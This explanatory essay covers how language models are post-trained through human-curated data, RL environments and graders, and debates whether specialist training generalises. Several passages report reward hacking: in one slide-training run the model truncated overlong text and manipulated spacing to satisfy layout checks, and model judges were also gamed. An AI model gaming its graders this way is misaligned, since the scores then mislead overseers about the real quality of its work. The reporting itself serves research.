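# Can Human-Curated Data and Specialist Fine-Tuning Make Language Models Generally Reliable?

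## How people teach language models to do particular work

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. This training gives it broad but uneven competence. It can draft a letter, explain a tax rule or write a short program, but it can get any of these wrong. Developers who want a model to do one kind of work well therefore train it further. Much of the material for this comes from people, who write example answers, build practice versions of office software and grade the results. Curated data is material like this that has been written, selected, corrected or graded for a purpose. Specialist fine-tuning is further training for one profession, product or kind of task.

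If a developer spends a year teaching a model to build slide decks, reconcile accounts and fix bugs in Python programs, the model may become dependable at only those three jobs, or it may become more dependable in general, including at jobs nobody thought to teach. On one view, the gains stay close to the tasks taught, and people's work shifts from doing tasks to teaching them. On another, enough variety in the training produces general competence, or models soon do the teaching themselves.

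### From general text to graded practice

Developers call the first stage pre-training. The model receives the start of a passage from a general collection of web pages, books and program code, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that came next gets a slightly higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it has had little training in completing tasks. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the general text, which seldom contains the patterns of a specific task or feedback on whether an attempt worked. Everything developers do to the model after this stage is called post-training.

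Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Someone collects pairs, each with a request x and a good answer y, and training makes the model more likely to produce y when given x. Formally, it minimises the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to y in response to x. The collection need not be large. Jiang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Zhou and others that used only 1,000 varied, high-quality pairs. But the examples show an expert for whom things are going well, so once the model makes a mistake the expert never made, no example covers its situation, and it tends to make further mistakes.

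For some work, the best answer is hard to write but fairly easy to recognise, so developers train the model on people's preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

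The feedback varies in how much of it comes from people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a reward model for helpfulness that was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier DeepSeek model chose the better answer in each pair. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, so that it would not favour whichever came first. DeepSeek used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final round of training, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without doing the work any better.

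Developers can do without the learned judge when a program can check the work. A mathematics grader compares the final answer with the correct one, and a coding grader runs the submitted program against a set of tests. Training a model on the results of these checks is reinforcement learning (RL) with automatic graders. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this way with no SFT beforehand. Its success rate on single attempts at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. People still had to supply questions with correct answers, but they didn't show the model any worked solutions at this stage.

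The stages do not always come in this order. DeepSeek trained the full R1 model with SFT on a few thousand example conversations, then RL, then SFT again on a mixture that included selected outputs from the model itself, and finally more RL.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A common recipe for the RL stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model receives a task and attempts it several times. The attempts differ, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. A grader scores each attempt, which gives scores r₁ to r_G for a group of G attempts, and each attempt i then gets an "advantage":

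$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Attempts that score above the group's average have a positive advantage, so the algorithm makes their tokens more probable. It makes the tokens in below-average attempts less probable. Older methods needed a separate model, often about as large as the one being trained, to estimate the expected score, but GRPO uses the group average instead.

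Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a slide deck, and a grader scores each one out of ten. The scores have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Advantage | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

The nine-point deck gets the strongest reinforcement. In the basic version, every token in the deck gets the same +2, whether it belongs to a clear chart or a clumsy title, so the signal doesn't show which parts were good. The method relies on repetition to distinguish them, since clumsy titles will also turn up in bad decks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts.

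If all eight decks had scored 5, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. So a task is useful only while the model's scores on it vary between attempts. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a project on mathematical training, discards any group without at least one right and one wrong answer. *CogEvol* (2026), which trains models to produce slides and interactive pages for students, adds a little random noise to the advantages when scores tie. This keeps the update from vanishing but gives no information about which attempt was better.

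Dividing by the standard deviation has an odd effect in small groups. *Learning to Present* (Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) trained a small model to make slides with only two attempts per task. With two attempts, the formula always gives +1 and −1, no matter how much better one deck scored than the other. Z.ai, the Chinese developer behind *GLM-5* (2026), subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

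GRPO also has safeguards against changing the model too much. One limits how much a single step can gain by changing a token's probability. Another, which is optional, penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam left out this penalty. Their run of 200 steps on selected data worked, but a run of 1,000 steps on the full collection ended in "mode collapse", where a model's outputs lose their variety.

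### A slide deck from start to finish

Most office work, unlike mathematics problems, doesn't come with answers, so someone has to build a place to practise, called an environment, and a way to keep score. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe an environment's parts: a state that changes (such as a half-finished slide deck), a set of permitted actions, an observation that comes back after each action, and a reward. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, explains this business using PowerPoint as an example, and several research groups have published their own slide-making runs, which provide real figures for the example.

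The human work starts before any software exists, when somebody decides that slides are worth teaching and chooses which decks to ask for. A model trained only on quarterly sales reviews isn't trained to write lecture notes.

Next, engineers build the copy. Thousands of attempts in the real application would be slow, costly and hard to reproduce, so the developer asks a data vendor for a clone. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that more than 35 companies had entered this trade by January 2026. They put the price of a cloned website at about $20,000, paid once, and the developer can reuse the clone for later models. An academic version can be simpler. Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam built one that consists of 14 tools, which the model uses to search the web, draft an outline, create, edit and reorder slides,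 and submit the deck. A deck takes 20 to 35 turns.

The next step is to write the rubric, the list of criteria by which a grader scores the deck. A vendor might hire McKinsey consultants or professional designers to write it, or to grade sample decks. A consultant could ask whether each title states a finding, whether every figure traces back to the client's spreadsheet, and whether the recommendation follows from the charts. Somebody then has to turn these judgements into a number, and much can be lost in the conversion. In Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam's grader, which averages six components, the largest part of the content score checks whether the slides mention words from the topic, which is easy to compute but a rather poor measure of relevance. A cleverer component gives a language model only the finished deck and has it try to reconstruct the original brief, on the theory that a muddled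 deck will make it guess wrong.

The same grader uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to score screenshots for visual quality. Researchers disagree about whether models are fit for this. *AeSlides* (2026) found that the models it tried were unreliable judges of slides (OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave cautious, middling scores to a wide range of them), and training against a model judge showed signs of reward hacking. Fixed rules can be hacked too, but engineers can usually see which rule the model is exploiting and fix it. *CogEvol* uses both, with 60% of the slide score coming from a model and 40% from rules.

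Before training starts, experts stress-test the clone, because the first version may have bugs and the first rubric may reward the wrong behaviour.

*GLM-5* describes one example of such training, in which Z.ai taught a model to make slides. Z.ai first used SFT so that the model could produce slides at all, then RL with a three-level grader. The grader inspected each page's code, measured the text boxes and pictures on the rendered page, and looked for abnormal white space. ChinaTalk calls the early output of such runs "slop". Early in Z.ai's run, only 40% of pages kept strictly to the 16:9 format, and text often ran over the edge.

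As the scores rose, some of the improvement was fake. The model cut off text that was too long, or manipulated the spacing until the measurements came out right. Z.ai's engineers rewrote the rendering software to close these loopholes, work they couldn't have finished in advance because the faults only showed up in the model's attempts. By the end, 92% of pages had the correct shape. Human judges gave GLM-5 an overall win rate of 67.5% against the older GLM-4.5, but the two models differ in much besides slide training, so that training probably doesn't explain the whole result.

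Some projects hire no consultants. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), by researchers at Peking University and Alibaba, used an automatic pipeline to turn source documents into 4,802 tasks with 209,966 rubric items, about 44 per task. This was not yet standard practice at the start of 2026. Kourabi and Patel reported that people wrote most rubrics, and that contractors from the relevant professions also designed tasks, wrote expected solutions and sometimes graded the model's work.

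### Reliable and general

A model is reliable at a kind of task if it nearly always succeeds at it. It is general if it can do many kinds of task, including kinds its developers did not prepare it for. A pocket calculator is reliable but not general, because it only does arithmetic. A chat model that can write legal letters, database queries and Latin, but fails one attempt in three at each, is general without being reliable.

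The slide environment is a bounded task set, meaning that its builders know the kinds of task, the tools and the criteria for success in advance. More practice and better grading can plausibly make a model very reliable within such a set. Real work also includes many situations that are each rare, such as a template that runs from right to left because the text is in Arabic, or a spreadsheet that contradicts the speaker's notes. Nobody would pay to build a training environment for either case alone, but together such cases make up much of the job.

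Transfer is improvement on tasks that the training did not cover. To check for it, researchers compare results on held-in tests, which come from the environments used in training, with results on held-out tests, which come from other environments. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* is a small example. Its training tasks imitated the style of a slide benchmark called PresentBench, so PresentBench was the held-in test. The held-out test was the slide-making portion of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. A model graded both tests.

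The researchers first trained Qwen-3.6-27B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, on demonstrations from a single stronger model. It gained 6.5 points on the held-in test but lost 2.3 on the held-out one. When they mixed three sets of demonstrations from two teachers and removed decks with visible faults, it gained 7.1 points on the held-in test and 4.9 on the held-out one. The two versions scored almost the same on the held-in test, so that test alone would not have revealed how much they differed on the held-out one.

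Held-out tests can also be very close to the training data, as with those two tests, which are both about slides. *DeepSeekMath* counts Chinese school mathematics as outside the domain of an RL stage that used questions related to two English-language mathematics benchmarks. The score on one Chinese test rose from 84.6% to 88.8% after that stage. This is transfer between similar tasks, so it is weak evidence about whether the model would get better at accounting.

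### One success in eight, or eight out of eight

Reliability needs a measure of its own, since most published scores are averages over single attempts. The chance of success in one attempt is pass@1. Two other measures describe what happens over k attempts: pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

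$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{k} = p^k$$

A model that succeeds on 75% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight attempts (1 − 0.25⁸, or about 99.998%). Its chance of succeeding on all eight is only about 10% (0.75⁸). To have a 90% chance of succeeding on all eight, it would need a success rate of about 98.7% per attempt.

Pass@k is the relevant measure when someone can review several attempts and keep the best, as Z.ai does when it generates several versions of a deck and retains only the highest-quality one as new training material. A firm that sends every deck straight to a client should care about pass^k. The same arithmetic applies to the pages of a single deck. If 92% of pages have the right shape and pages fail independently, all ten pages of a deck will have the right shape only about 43% of the time.

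The assumption of independence is often false. Pages in one deck share a template, so errors on them will tend to occur together, which would make the 43% too pessimistic. Tasks also differ in difficulty. A model that always succeeds at three tasks out of four and never at the fourth has an average pass@1 of 75%, like the model above, but its pass@8 and pass^8 are also 75%. Such a model is much easier to work with because its user can learn which tasks not to give it. Only repeated runs of each task can show which of these two models a real one resembles.

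## The case that each skill has to be taught separately

If a model always fails at one task in four, its developer can train it on the fourth. Then its users find a fifth. Several well-known researchers and writers think this would go on without end, because the training fixes the task it was aimed at and not much else. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models get better at a kind of work mainly because developers prepare data or environments for that kind of work.
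2. What a model learns from this preparation spreads only a little way to other kinds of work.
3. A real job consists of an endless supply of small tasks, many of them peculiar to one workplace, and the tasks keep changing.
4. So no amount of preparation will cover a whole job.

No single author puts it in quite this form. The steps come from several people, who disagree about what follows from them.

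### One patch at a time

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, explains the first two premises in a letter to readers, *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He grants that language models are far more general than earlier programs, which could do only one task, such as predicting house prices or playing chess. He credits this to the huge range of topics on the public web. But developers have now used nearly all of the open web, and models trained on it still struggle to use simple websites reliably or to write in some styles that many editors could manage.

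To improve a model in some niche of finance, researchers have to find or generate a lot of text about that niche, remove bad material and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To get it to use a browser, they have to build many environments. People have read and practised far less, yet they can do a much wider range of tasks. Ng doesn't claim to know why. Perhaps people learn continuously from feedback, or take in images better than models do.

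He still expects piecemeal improvements, together with the limited generalising that models manage, to keep progress rapid. But he rejects the idea that language models will lead within a few years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is much less hopeful about language models. In a May 2024 interview, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he argued that they answer accurately only if someone has fed them the right training data. The Financial Times' *Meta AI chief says large language models will not reach human intelligence* paraphrases him as saying that they learn only when human engineers intervene to train them on the information. In a published conversation with a Google executive, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions*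 (2026), he argues that paying experts to write answers for supervised fine-tuning becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions widens. He adds that there will always be many uncommon questions for which nobody wrote an answer, and that a model that had seemed brilliant can miss something basic when asked one of them.

LeCun blames the design of language models, which produce an answer one token after another without searching for a good plan. He would rather build systems around a "world model", a component that predicts what state the world will be in after a given action. Such a system could try out actions in advance and so cope with a situation it had never met. He has held to this view, telling an audience in Paris on 16 September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront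 pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He also has a financial interest in it, since his new company, AMI, raised a reported $1bn to build world models, as Dina (2026) notes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. But he concedes that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

The long tail of possible questions is a good argument against training on answers written by experts. It is a weaker argument against reinforcement learning (RL), where a grader can score millions of answers that no expert wrote. LeCun accepts that a computer can check programs and proofs, though he thinks other work usually needs a person to judge it. People also face an infinite number of questions, so that number alone doesn't show that each skill has to be taught separately. That depends on how many new questions a model learns to answer from each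 lesson.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues from what models can and can't do that they seem to get good at whatever they have had a chance to practise, rather than accumulating a single general ability. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.) He is mainly arguing against the belief that automating AI research would soon produce superhuman ability at everything. He points out that models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law. He also cites Mechanize, a company that builds environments, which describes each one as a week's work by one engineer on one failure observed in a leading model.

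Reed thinks pre-training can't supply the missing practice because, for most work, the general training data contains writing about the task but no record of anyone doing it. It might include articles about raising money from investors, for example, but not a record of a fundraising round. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model that learned more from each example wouldn't help where there are no examples. Programming is the big exception, since the code on the web is the work itself.

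Uneven skills are evidence that practice matters, but much weaker evidence that practice at one task doesn't help with others, because a model whose skills all rose together at different speeds would also look uneven. Reed admits that RL may generalise better than he thinks, but says he would have expected AI companies to demonstrate it by now if it did. He also mentions in a footnote that Mechanize itself seems to expect the broader generalisation he doubts.

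### The dot that might be a macrophage

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) gives the best-known illustration of the third premise in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. (He is not the Patel who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis report on environments.) At a dinner, he and an AI researcher asked a biologist what AI would struggle with in her work. She said she had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem for deep learning and that "we could easily train for that".

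Patel thinks this reply misses why anyone employs the biologist. A developer could train a model to recognise macrophages on slides prepared the way this laboratory prepares them, but the laboratory would need another training run for each new small task, which would not be worth the effort. A person picks such things up from a few corrections or from experience. Patel reckons that a worker does a hundred things a day that need judgement and knowledge of the context, and that these tasks differ between people and from day to day.

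Patel's objection is mostly about cost. He agrees that it makes sense to train models in advance on common tools like browsers and terminals, and a developer can spread the price of a cloned website over everyone who uses a browser. The cost of the macrophage classifier can't be spread this way because it has only one customer.

He uses this to pose a dilemma for people who expect AGI soon and are also enthusiastic about RL. Either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, in which case teaching them Excel beforehand is pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not near. By AGI he means something like the ability to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

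One reply is that the clumsy training only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how models can learn from experience. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make consultants' slides. Since developers pay for that training, he infers that they expect their models to keep generalising badly. This inference is shaky, because a developer who expected models to learn on the job in three years would still pay for slide training today if customers wanted better slides next spring.

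The dilemma also leaves out a middle case, where models learn a little on the job and some of what they learn transfers to other tasks. A medical degree doesn't teach a doctor one hospital's filing system, but it makes the first month there a lot easier. Similarly, a model that already knows Excel would have less to learn at a new firm. In this middle case, training models in advance would be worth paying for, and AGI could still be a long way off.

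Patel himself more or less expects this. He predicted that developers would release a first version of continual learning (his term for lasting on-the-job learning) in 2026, and that human-level ability might take another five to ten years. He also expected models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without automating all knowledge work. So preparation is pointless only if on-the-job learning arrives soon and nearly complete. The claim that AGI is not near holds up better, though partly because 95% of jobs is a high bar.

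### Skill that developers can buy

High test scores may not be evidence that models are already general, even though the scores have risen on one test after another. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explains why in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). When a person plays chess well, we can assume that they learned it, because nobody is born knowing chess, and that someone who learned chess could learn many other things. We can't make the same inference about a machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but neither the program nor what its builders had learned was useful for anything except similar board games.

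According to Chollet, developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of the task, as with Deep Blue, or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has met along with the right response. When it meets a new situation, it finds the closest stored one and gives the same response. With enough stored examples, this program could master any video game. But its ability to generalise depends entirely on its rule for deciding which situations are close, so adding more examples doesn't improve that ability.

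His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Chollet distinguishes degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs the system hasn't seen. Broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a whole area of activity, such as a robot making coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. In the strictest sense, he counts a situation as new only if neither the system nor its developers have met it before. Many held-out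 tests fail this condition because the developers know what is being tested. For example, a team that trains a model on slides knows what the other slide benchmark looks like.

His definition of intelligence follows from this. A system is intelligent to the extent that it is efficient at turning what it started with, and what it has experienced since, into skill at tasks that demand something new. In simplified form:

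$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of}\; \frac{\text{skill}\times\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors}+\text{experience}}$$

The full version also weights each task by how much we value it and averages over the courses of training the system might receive. Chollet measures the other quantities against the shortest program that would solve the task. Priors are the share of that program already present in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale. Generalisation difficulty, between 0 and 1, is the share of the program that remains unexplained even if you know the starting system and the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

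Suppose two models both reach a skill of 0.9 at making slide decks for a new client. Each model's score is its skill times the difficulty of the task, divided by the sum of what was built in and what it got from practice. The first model had 0.5 of the solution built in and got another 0.4 from practice decks, which leaves a difficulty of 0.1, so it scores 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.4), or 0.1. The second had 0.2 built in and got 0.1 from practice, which leaves a difficulty of 0.7, so it scores 0.9 × 0.7 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 2.1. The second model counts as 21 times as intelligent on this task, even though the client gets equally good decks from both.

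These figures are invented, and nobody could work out the real ones. There is no general method for finding the length of a shortest program, and nobody knows how much of a given task already appears in a model's trillions of training tokens. As a practical substitute, Chollet created a set of puzzles called ARC, which require only the basic knowledge he thinks people are born with.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet himself says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid. The case for teaching each skill separately needs only his weaker claim that a high score on a task the developers prepared for is poor evidence about tasks they didn't prepare for. That claim doesn't establish that any particular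 model generalises badly. Chollet did argue in 2019 that deep-learning systems generalised only locally, but his evidence came from before today's language models, and he left open that later methods might do better.

He also thinks skill is the right thing to measure if you only want the specified task done. A firm that needs only quarterly sales decks can ignore the formula.

### Expert systems, Cyc and "The Bitter Lesson"

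AI researchers have tried before to give machines human expertise one piece at a time. Chollet recounts that they once widely believed they would solve intelligence by writing down human skills as rules and human knowledge as databases. This led to commercial expert systems, which engineers built by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. It did well on cases its rules covered but could not help with others.

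Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to fill the gaps by writing down common sense as well. His staff entered statements about everyday life in a logical language, on the theory that a system with enough of them could learn the rest by reading. After decades of work and millions of statements, Cyc still needed people to write them.

Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who describes the billions of dollars paid to doctors, PhDs and other experts as "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era". Experts now supply examples of their reasoning instead of rules. Millidge takes the need for this effort as a sign that models still lack some core ability to learn, and says he has moved his forecast for AGI slightly later because of it.

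The comparison with MYCIN is limited, because a fine-tuned model starts with everything it learned in pre-training and will at least attempt any request, while MYCIN could do nothing with a case its rules didn't cover. But if the second premise is right, developers still face a similar task, because they have to teach the model each area of expertise separately.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, draws the best-known moral from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the subject into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but in the long run it stops helping and even gets in the way. Then a breakthrough comes from people who relied on general methods, above all search and learning, and on much more computing power.

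Both sides cite Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" in their support. John D. Cook (2025) writes in *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* that he came to the essay through an article that hailed Grok 3, a large language model from xAI, as another win for the lesson. Sceptics can point to Sutton's closing remarks, where he asks for "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", because a consultant's rubric for slide decks looks much like something people have already discovered.

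Post-training includes both the search and learning that Sutton recommends, as in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training on its own attempts, and expert demonstrations, which are closer to what he warns against. We can't tell from Sutton's essay which of the two produces more of the gains.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, questions how wide a range of problems Sutton's lesson applies to. All of Sutton's examples had a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly, but much office work does not.

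Sceptics who rely on Sutton also have to accept his conclusion that a more general method eventually wins. If building environments is today's version of hand-written chess knowledge, it will level off and a more general method will replace it. The sceptics would then be right that preparation can never cover a whole job with the current method, but they might be wrong about its successor.

### Which premises are open to testing

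The first premise is at least partly documented, since developers buy environments, rubrics and expert answers on a large scale. But they don't generally publish how much of a new model's improvement came from this material and how much from bigger or better pre-training. Reed cites two analysts, Millidge and Anson Ho, who credit better data more than better algorithms for the growth in what a given amount of computing can achieve. That supports the case, but better data could also mean cleaner general training data.

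The argument depends on its second premise, which is entirely empirical. Ng, LeCun, Reed and Patel mostly support it with comparisons to people and inferences from how developers spend their money, neither of which measures transfer. In the slide experiment, researchers at Peking University and Alibaba measured transfer on a small scale, and the held-out score fell after one set of demonstrations and rose after another. So the amount of transfer seems to depend on how developers teach a skill, and there may be no single figure for language models in general.

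It's harder to say what would test the third premise, because the number of tasks in a job depends on how you count them. Identifying macrophages on slides from two laboratories could be one task or two. If a model that learned from the first laboratory's slides could read the second's, nobody would count them separately. Anyone who calls the tasks endless is therefore already assuming some of what the second premise says about transfer.

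Part of the third premise doesn't depend on this. Jobs are full of local facts that no developer could know in advance, such as which client dislikes pie charts. However well a model generalises, someone has to give it these facts, but that doesn't have to involve training. The laboratory could include twenty labelled pictures of dots with its request, and a model may be able to work from those for as long as they stay in its context. Patel acknowledges that this ability, known as in-context learning, can be very powerful, but he complains that models have no robust and efficient way to pick up the skills that a particular company needs.

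If all three premises hold and preparation never covers a whole job, how much that matters depends on how the job's hours are divided among kinds of task. A job might have 1,000 kinds of task, where the most common kind takes the most time, the second takes half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. Training a model on the 100 most common kinds would cover 69% of the hours, and reaching 91% would require teaching it 400 more. But with partial transfer, if each lesson also covered four related kinds of task, the original 100 lessons could at best cover the same 500 kinds.

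If the tasks are separate, 91% is an excellent result. The biologist hands over the covered tasks and does the others herself, which saves the laboratory most of her time. This assumes that the model is reliable at what it was taught and that she knows which tasks those are. Ng's rapid, piecemeal progress would look like this. But if a project is twenty tasks in a row, drawn at random from the same mix of hours, the chance that the model's training covers all twenty is about 14%. In the other 86% of projects, someone has to notice any task the model can't do and step in.

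## The case that enough varied tasks produce general skill

Proponents of this view agree that narrow training produces narrow skill, but argue that training on a thousand varied tasks may give a model general skill, not just a thousand separate skills. Beyond some breadth, learning a separate trick for every task takes more capacity and training than learning one method that works on all of them, so the general method becomes the easiest thing for the model to learn.

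### Memorising sums and learning to add

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern wrote after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, describes a large neural network as a vast number of small models inside one big one. The small models that memorise pieces of the data learn fastest. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a procedure that adds. But a table of the sums of any two numbers below a million would have a trillion entries, and GPT-3 has only 175 billion parameters. If the training text contains enough arithmetic, memorising it takes more space than learning to add, so the simplest model that still predicts the text is one that can add.

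Gwern uses this to argue that the long tail, which sceptics cite, is a reason to expect general skill. If no model can memorise all the rare cases, a model that handles them must have learned something general. This is true, but it doesn't show that any model will handle them. Until GPT-3's results persuaded him, Gwern says, the argument had long felt like a magic trick, because models might have needed more text than exists, or might have gone on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

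In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) produced the switch from memorizing training tasks to using a general method in a model small enough to study. The tasks were numerical, but each one is like working out how a particular town prices its houses. Each house is a list of eight numbers, x, and each town has its own eight weights, w. A house's price, y, is the weighted sum of its numbers plus random noise. The model sees 16 houses from one town in sequence and predicts each price from the earlier houses and their prices.

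There are two good ways to do this. One is to remember all M towns from training and average their weights, counting a town more heavily the better it fits the prices so far:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{remember}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^{\top}x_j)^2\Big)$$

The other is to ignore the old towns and solve for the new town's weights directly, a method called ridge regression:

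$$\hat{w}_{\text{solve}}=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, X and y hold the houses and prices seen so far, and I is the identity matrix. Remembering is the best possible method for towns in the training data, and solving is the best possible for new towns.

With up to about 64 towns in training, the model behaved as if it remembered them, and it did badly in new towns. More examples from the same towns pushed it further towards remembering until the number of towns reached a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, above which more examples pushed it towards solving the task instead. It then came close to the best possible performance in towns it had never seen, even though remembering would have given a slightly better training score. Larger models needed more towns before they switched, and a stronger penalty on large parameters made the switch happen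 with fewer towns. Both results fit the idea that a model stops memorising when doing so takes too much of its capacity.

So variety can produce a general method. The experiment is much less informative about how much variety office work would need, because a new town differs from the old ones in only eight numbers.

Experiments with video games had a similar result and a similar limit. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 16 simple games with computer-generated levels. Agents that practised on a small set of levels did much worse on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many of the games, adding levels beyond a certain number also raised scores on the training levels, apparently because practice on some levels helped with others. But each agent was tested only on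 new levels of the game it had trained on.

### What GPT-3 replaced

The best precedent for the argument is what happened to language models in 2020. Until then, the usual way to get strong results on a language task was to fine-tune a pre-trained model on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) objected to this in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, for reasons much like those of today's sceptics. They argued that nobody could collect a large dataset for every useful task, from correcting grammar to criticising a short story, and that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset could exploit accidental patterns in it, so that its test score exaggerated its real ability.

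OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a broad collection of text and did not fine-tune it. To give it a task, the researchers wrote an instruction, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and the model continued the text. GPT-3 scored 85 on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. A smaller model had scored 55 the year before, more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned systems. GPT-3 also answered 71.2% of the quiz questions in TriviaQA correctly, which matched or beat every fine-tuned model that also had to answer from memory. It still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

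It is less clear how new these tasks were to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learned them from the examples or recognised them from training. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) points out that many websites are just lists of trivia questions with answers, and training on those is direct practice for a quiz. A sceptic can therefore say that GPT-3 was good at what it had practised, as Tom Reed says of models in general. The reply is that nobody had to plan the practice, because a broad enough collection of text already contained it.

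Two projects in 2021 deliberately varied the training tasks, using a form of SFT called instruction tuning, in which the examples come from many tasks and each begins with an instruction in ordinary language. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 kinds of task for *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They held back one kind at a time, trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the rest, and tested it on the kind they had held back. The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model was given worked examples in the prompt.

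Wei and colleagues also varied how many kinds of task they trained on, from one to seven. Average scores on three unseen kinds rose with every addition except sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), and they were still rising at seven. But in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training worsened performance on unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may have used up all of the small models' capacity. Even the large model improved on only three of seven tests that asked it to finish a sentence or choose an ending, probably because pre-training had already taught it to continue text.

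The other project produced T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. It matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task it had not trained on, despite being about a sixteenth of the size. The project invited the public to write instruction templates, and 36 contributors helped build a collection of 2,073. Training with more wordings per dataset raised the typical score on unseen tasks and made the model less sensitive to how a request was phrased. Adding more datasets generally raised the typical score too, but didn't consistently reduce that sensitivity.

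### Ten thousand years of practice

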